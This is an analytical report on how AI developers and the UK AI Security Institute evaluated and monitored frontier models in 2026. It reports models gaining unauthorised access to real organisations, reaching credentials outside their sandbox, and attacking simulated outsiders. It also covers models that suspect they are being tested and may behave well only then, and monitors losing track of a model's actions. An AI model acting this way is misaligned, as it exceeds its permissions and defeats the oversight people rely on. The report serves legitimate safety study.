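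Both claims are plausible, but the tests do not fully establish them. If half of all runs would otherwise have led to an attack, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 200 runs leading to one. During its investigation, OpenAI also used hindsight to make its monitor better at finding the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. If the current monitoring includes those improvements, testing it on the same incident is like judging Cooke's performance weights on the seed questions used to set them. The claim about production safeguards mostly concerns released products. OpenAI had switched those safeguards off because they would have spoiled the measurement, so it needed other safeguards that would not interfere with it.

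The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* objects that OpenAI's technical report includes almost none of its employees' reasoning. Readers therefore cannot tell whether someone estimated the risk of running the tests without monitoring and got it wrong, or whether nobody considered the risk.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training by reinforcement learning and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. When the system raises its most serious alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This applies Anthropic's reasoning of May 2025 to decisions made within minutes, because work stops unless someone can rule out the danger.

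### Claude Mythos 5.2 and models that suspect a test

Like OpenAI, Anthropic misjudged its tests. In July 2026, it said that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, according to The Next Web. In November, Anthropic judged that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 had a low risk of behaving unsafely when the stakes were high, Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

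Part of the evidence for the "low" risk rating came from a test in which Anthropic weakened the barriers around the model. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic still had to judge whether 3.1% in a test meant "low" risk in real use. In 2025 it had called a similar risk "very low". The risk may have grown, or the two reports may have defined it differently, but readers cannot tell without numbers.

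Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assessed an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Three days after publishing it, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. Readers who relied on the original wording might have been too confident in how the components would work together.

A more general problem is that models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than its other recent models, and said this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model follows its developers' intended goals. *UK AISI Alignment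 Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute runs such tests. The institute places a model in a simulated AI company as a research assistant, watches whether it sabotages safety research, and separately examines whether it can tell a test from real use.

The figure for Mythos Preview had been about 29%, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. That figure came from Anthropic's own tests, so the two percentages do not show a trend. The suspicion was most common in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown.

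Suppose a model would misbehave in 3% of real tasks but behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Testers run it 1,000 times, and it suspects a test in 960 of those runs. Only the other 40 show how it would really behave, and the chance that it behaves well in all 40 is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%. If it never suspected a test, the testers would expect about 30 failures in the 1,000 runs and would almost certainly see some.

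Suspicion also makes a test that does find failures harder to interpret. If 31 of the 1,000 runs failed and suspicion made no difference, the true rate would be about 3.1%. If all 31 failures came from the 40 runs without suspicion, it would be about 78%. It could also be close to zero, because a model may do something harmful only because it thinks nothing is real. The UK institute raised this possibility about Astra's attacks on simulated outsiders, but noted that other models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits. Because the true rate could be higher or lower than the measured one, nobody can correct for suspicion by simply raising or lowering the estimate. A model that considers whether it is being tested also does not necessarily act on that thought, and the 96% alone does not show that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything.

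Developers can check whether awareness of being tested explains a model's results by looking only at runs in which it shows no suspicion. OpenAI did this in its simulation of engineers' tasks, where Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases. In tasks where neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol showed awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags, close to the 53% for all tasks. This makes awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement, although a model could suspect a test without writing it down. The check would work badly if a model showed awareness in 96% of runs, because few runs would be left and those might be unusual in other ways.

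Developers can also make tests more realistic. OpenAI built its simulation from real conversations. When another model had to identify the original continuation alongside Astra's simulated one, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation. This approach works best for ordinary tasks, because developers have plenty of real examples of them. They have few or no real examples of a model in a position to cause a catastrophe, so they have to invent those scenarios, and those are the ones a model is most likely to recognise as tests.

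Adding more experts would not solve the problem. If ten specialists all read the same test results, and the model behaved differently because it suspected a test, all ten would be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement would reflect their shared evidence more than the model itself. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that developers should rely less on tests before release and more on gradual release, monitoring of real use and incident handling. These methods produce evidence only after some people are exposed to the risk, and they depend on monitors that, in Astra's case, had become less able to detect what the model was doing.
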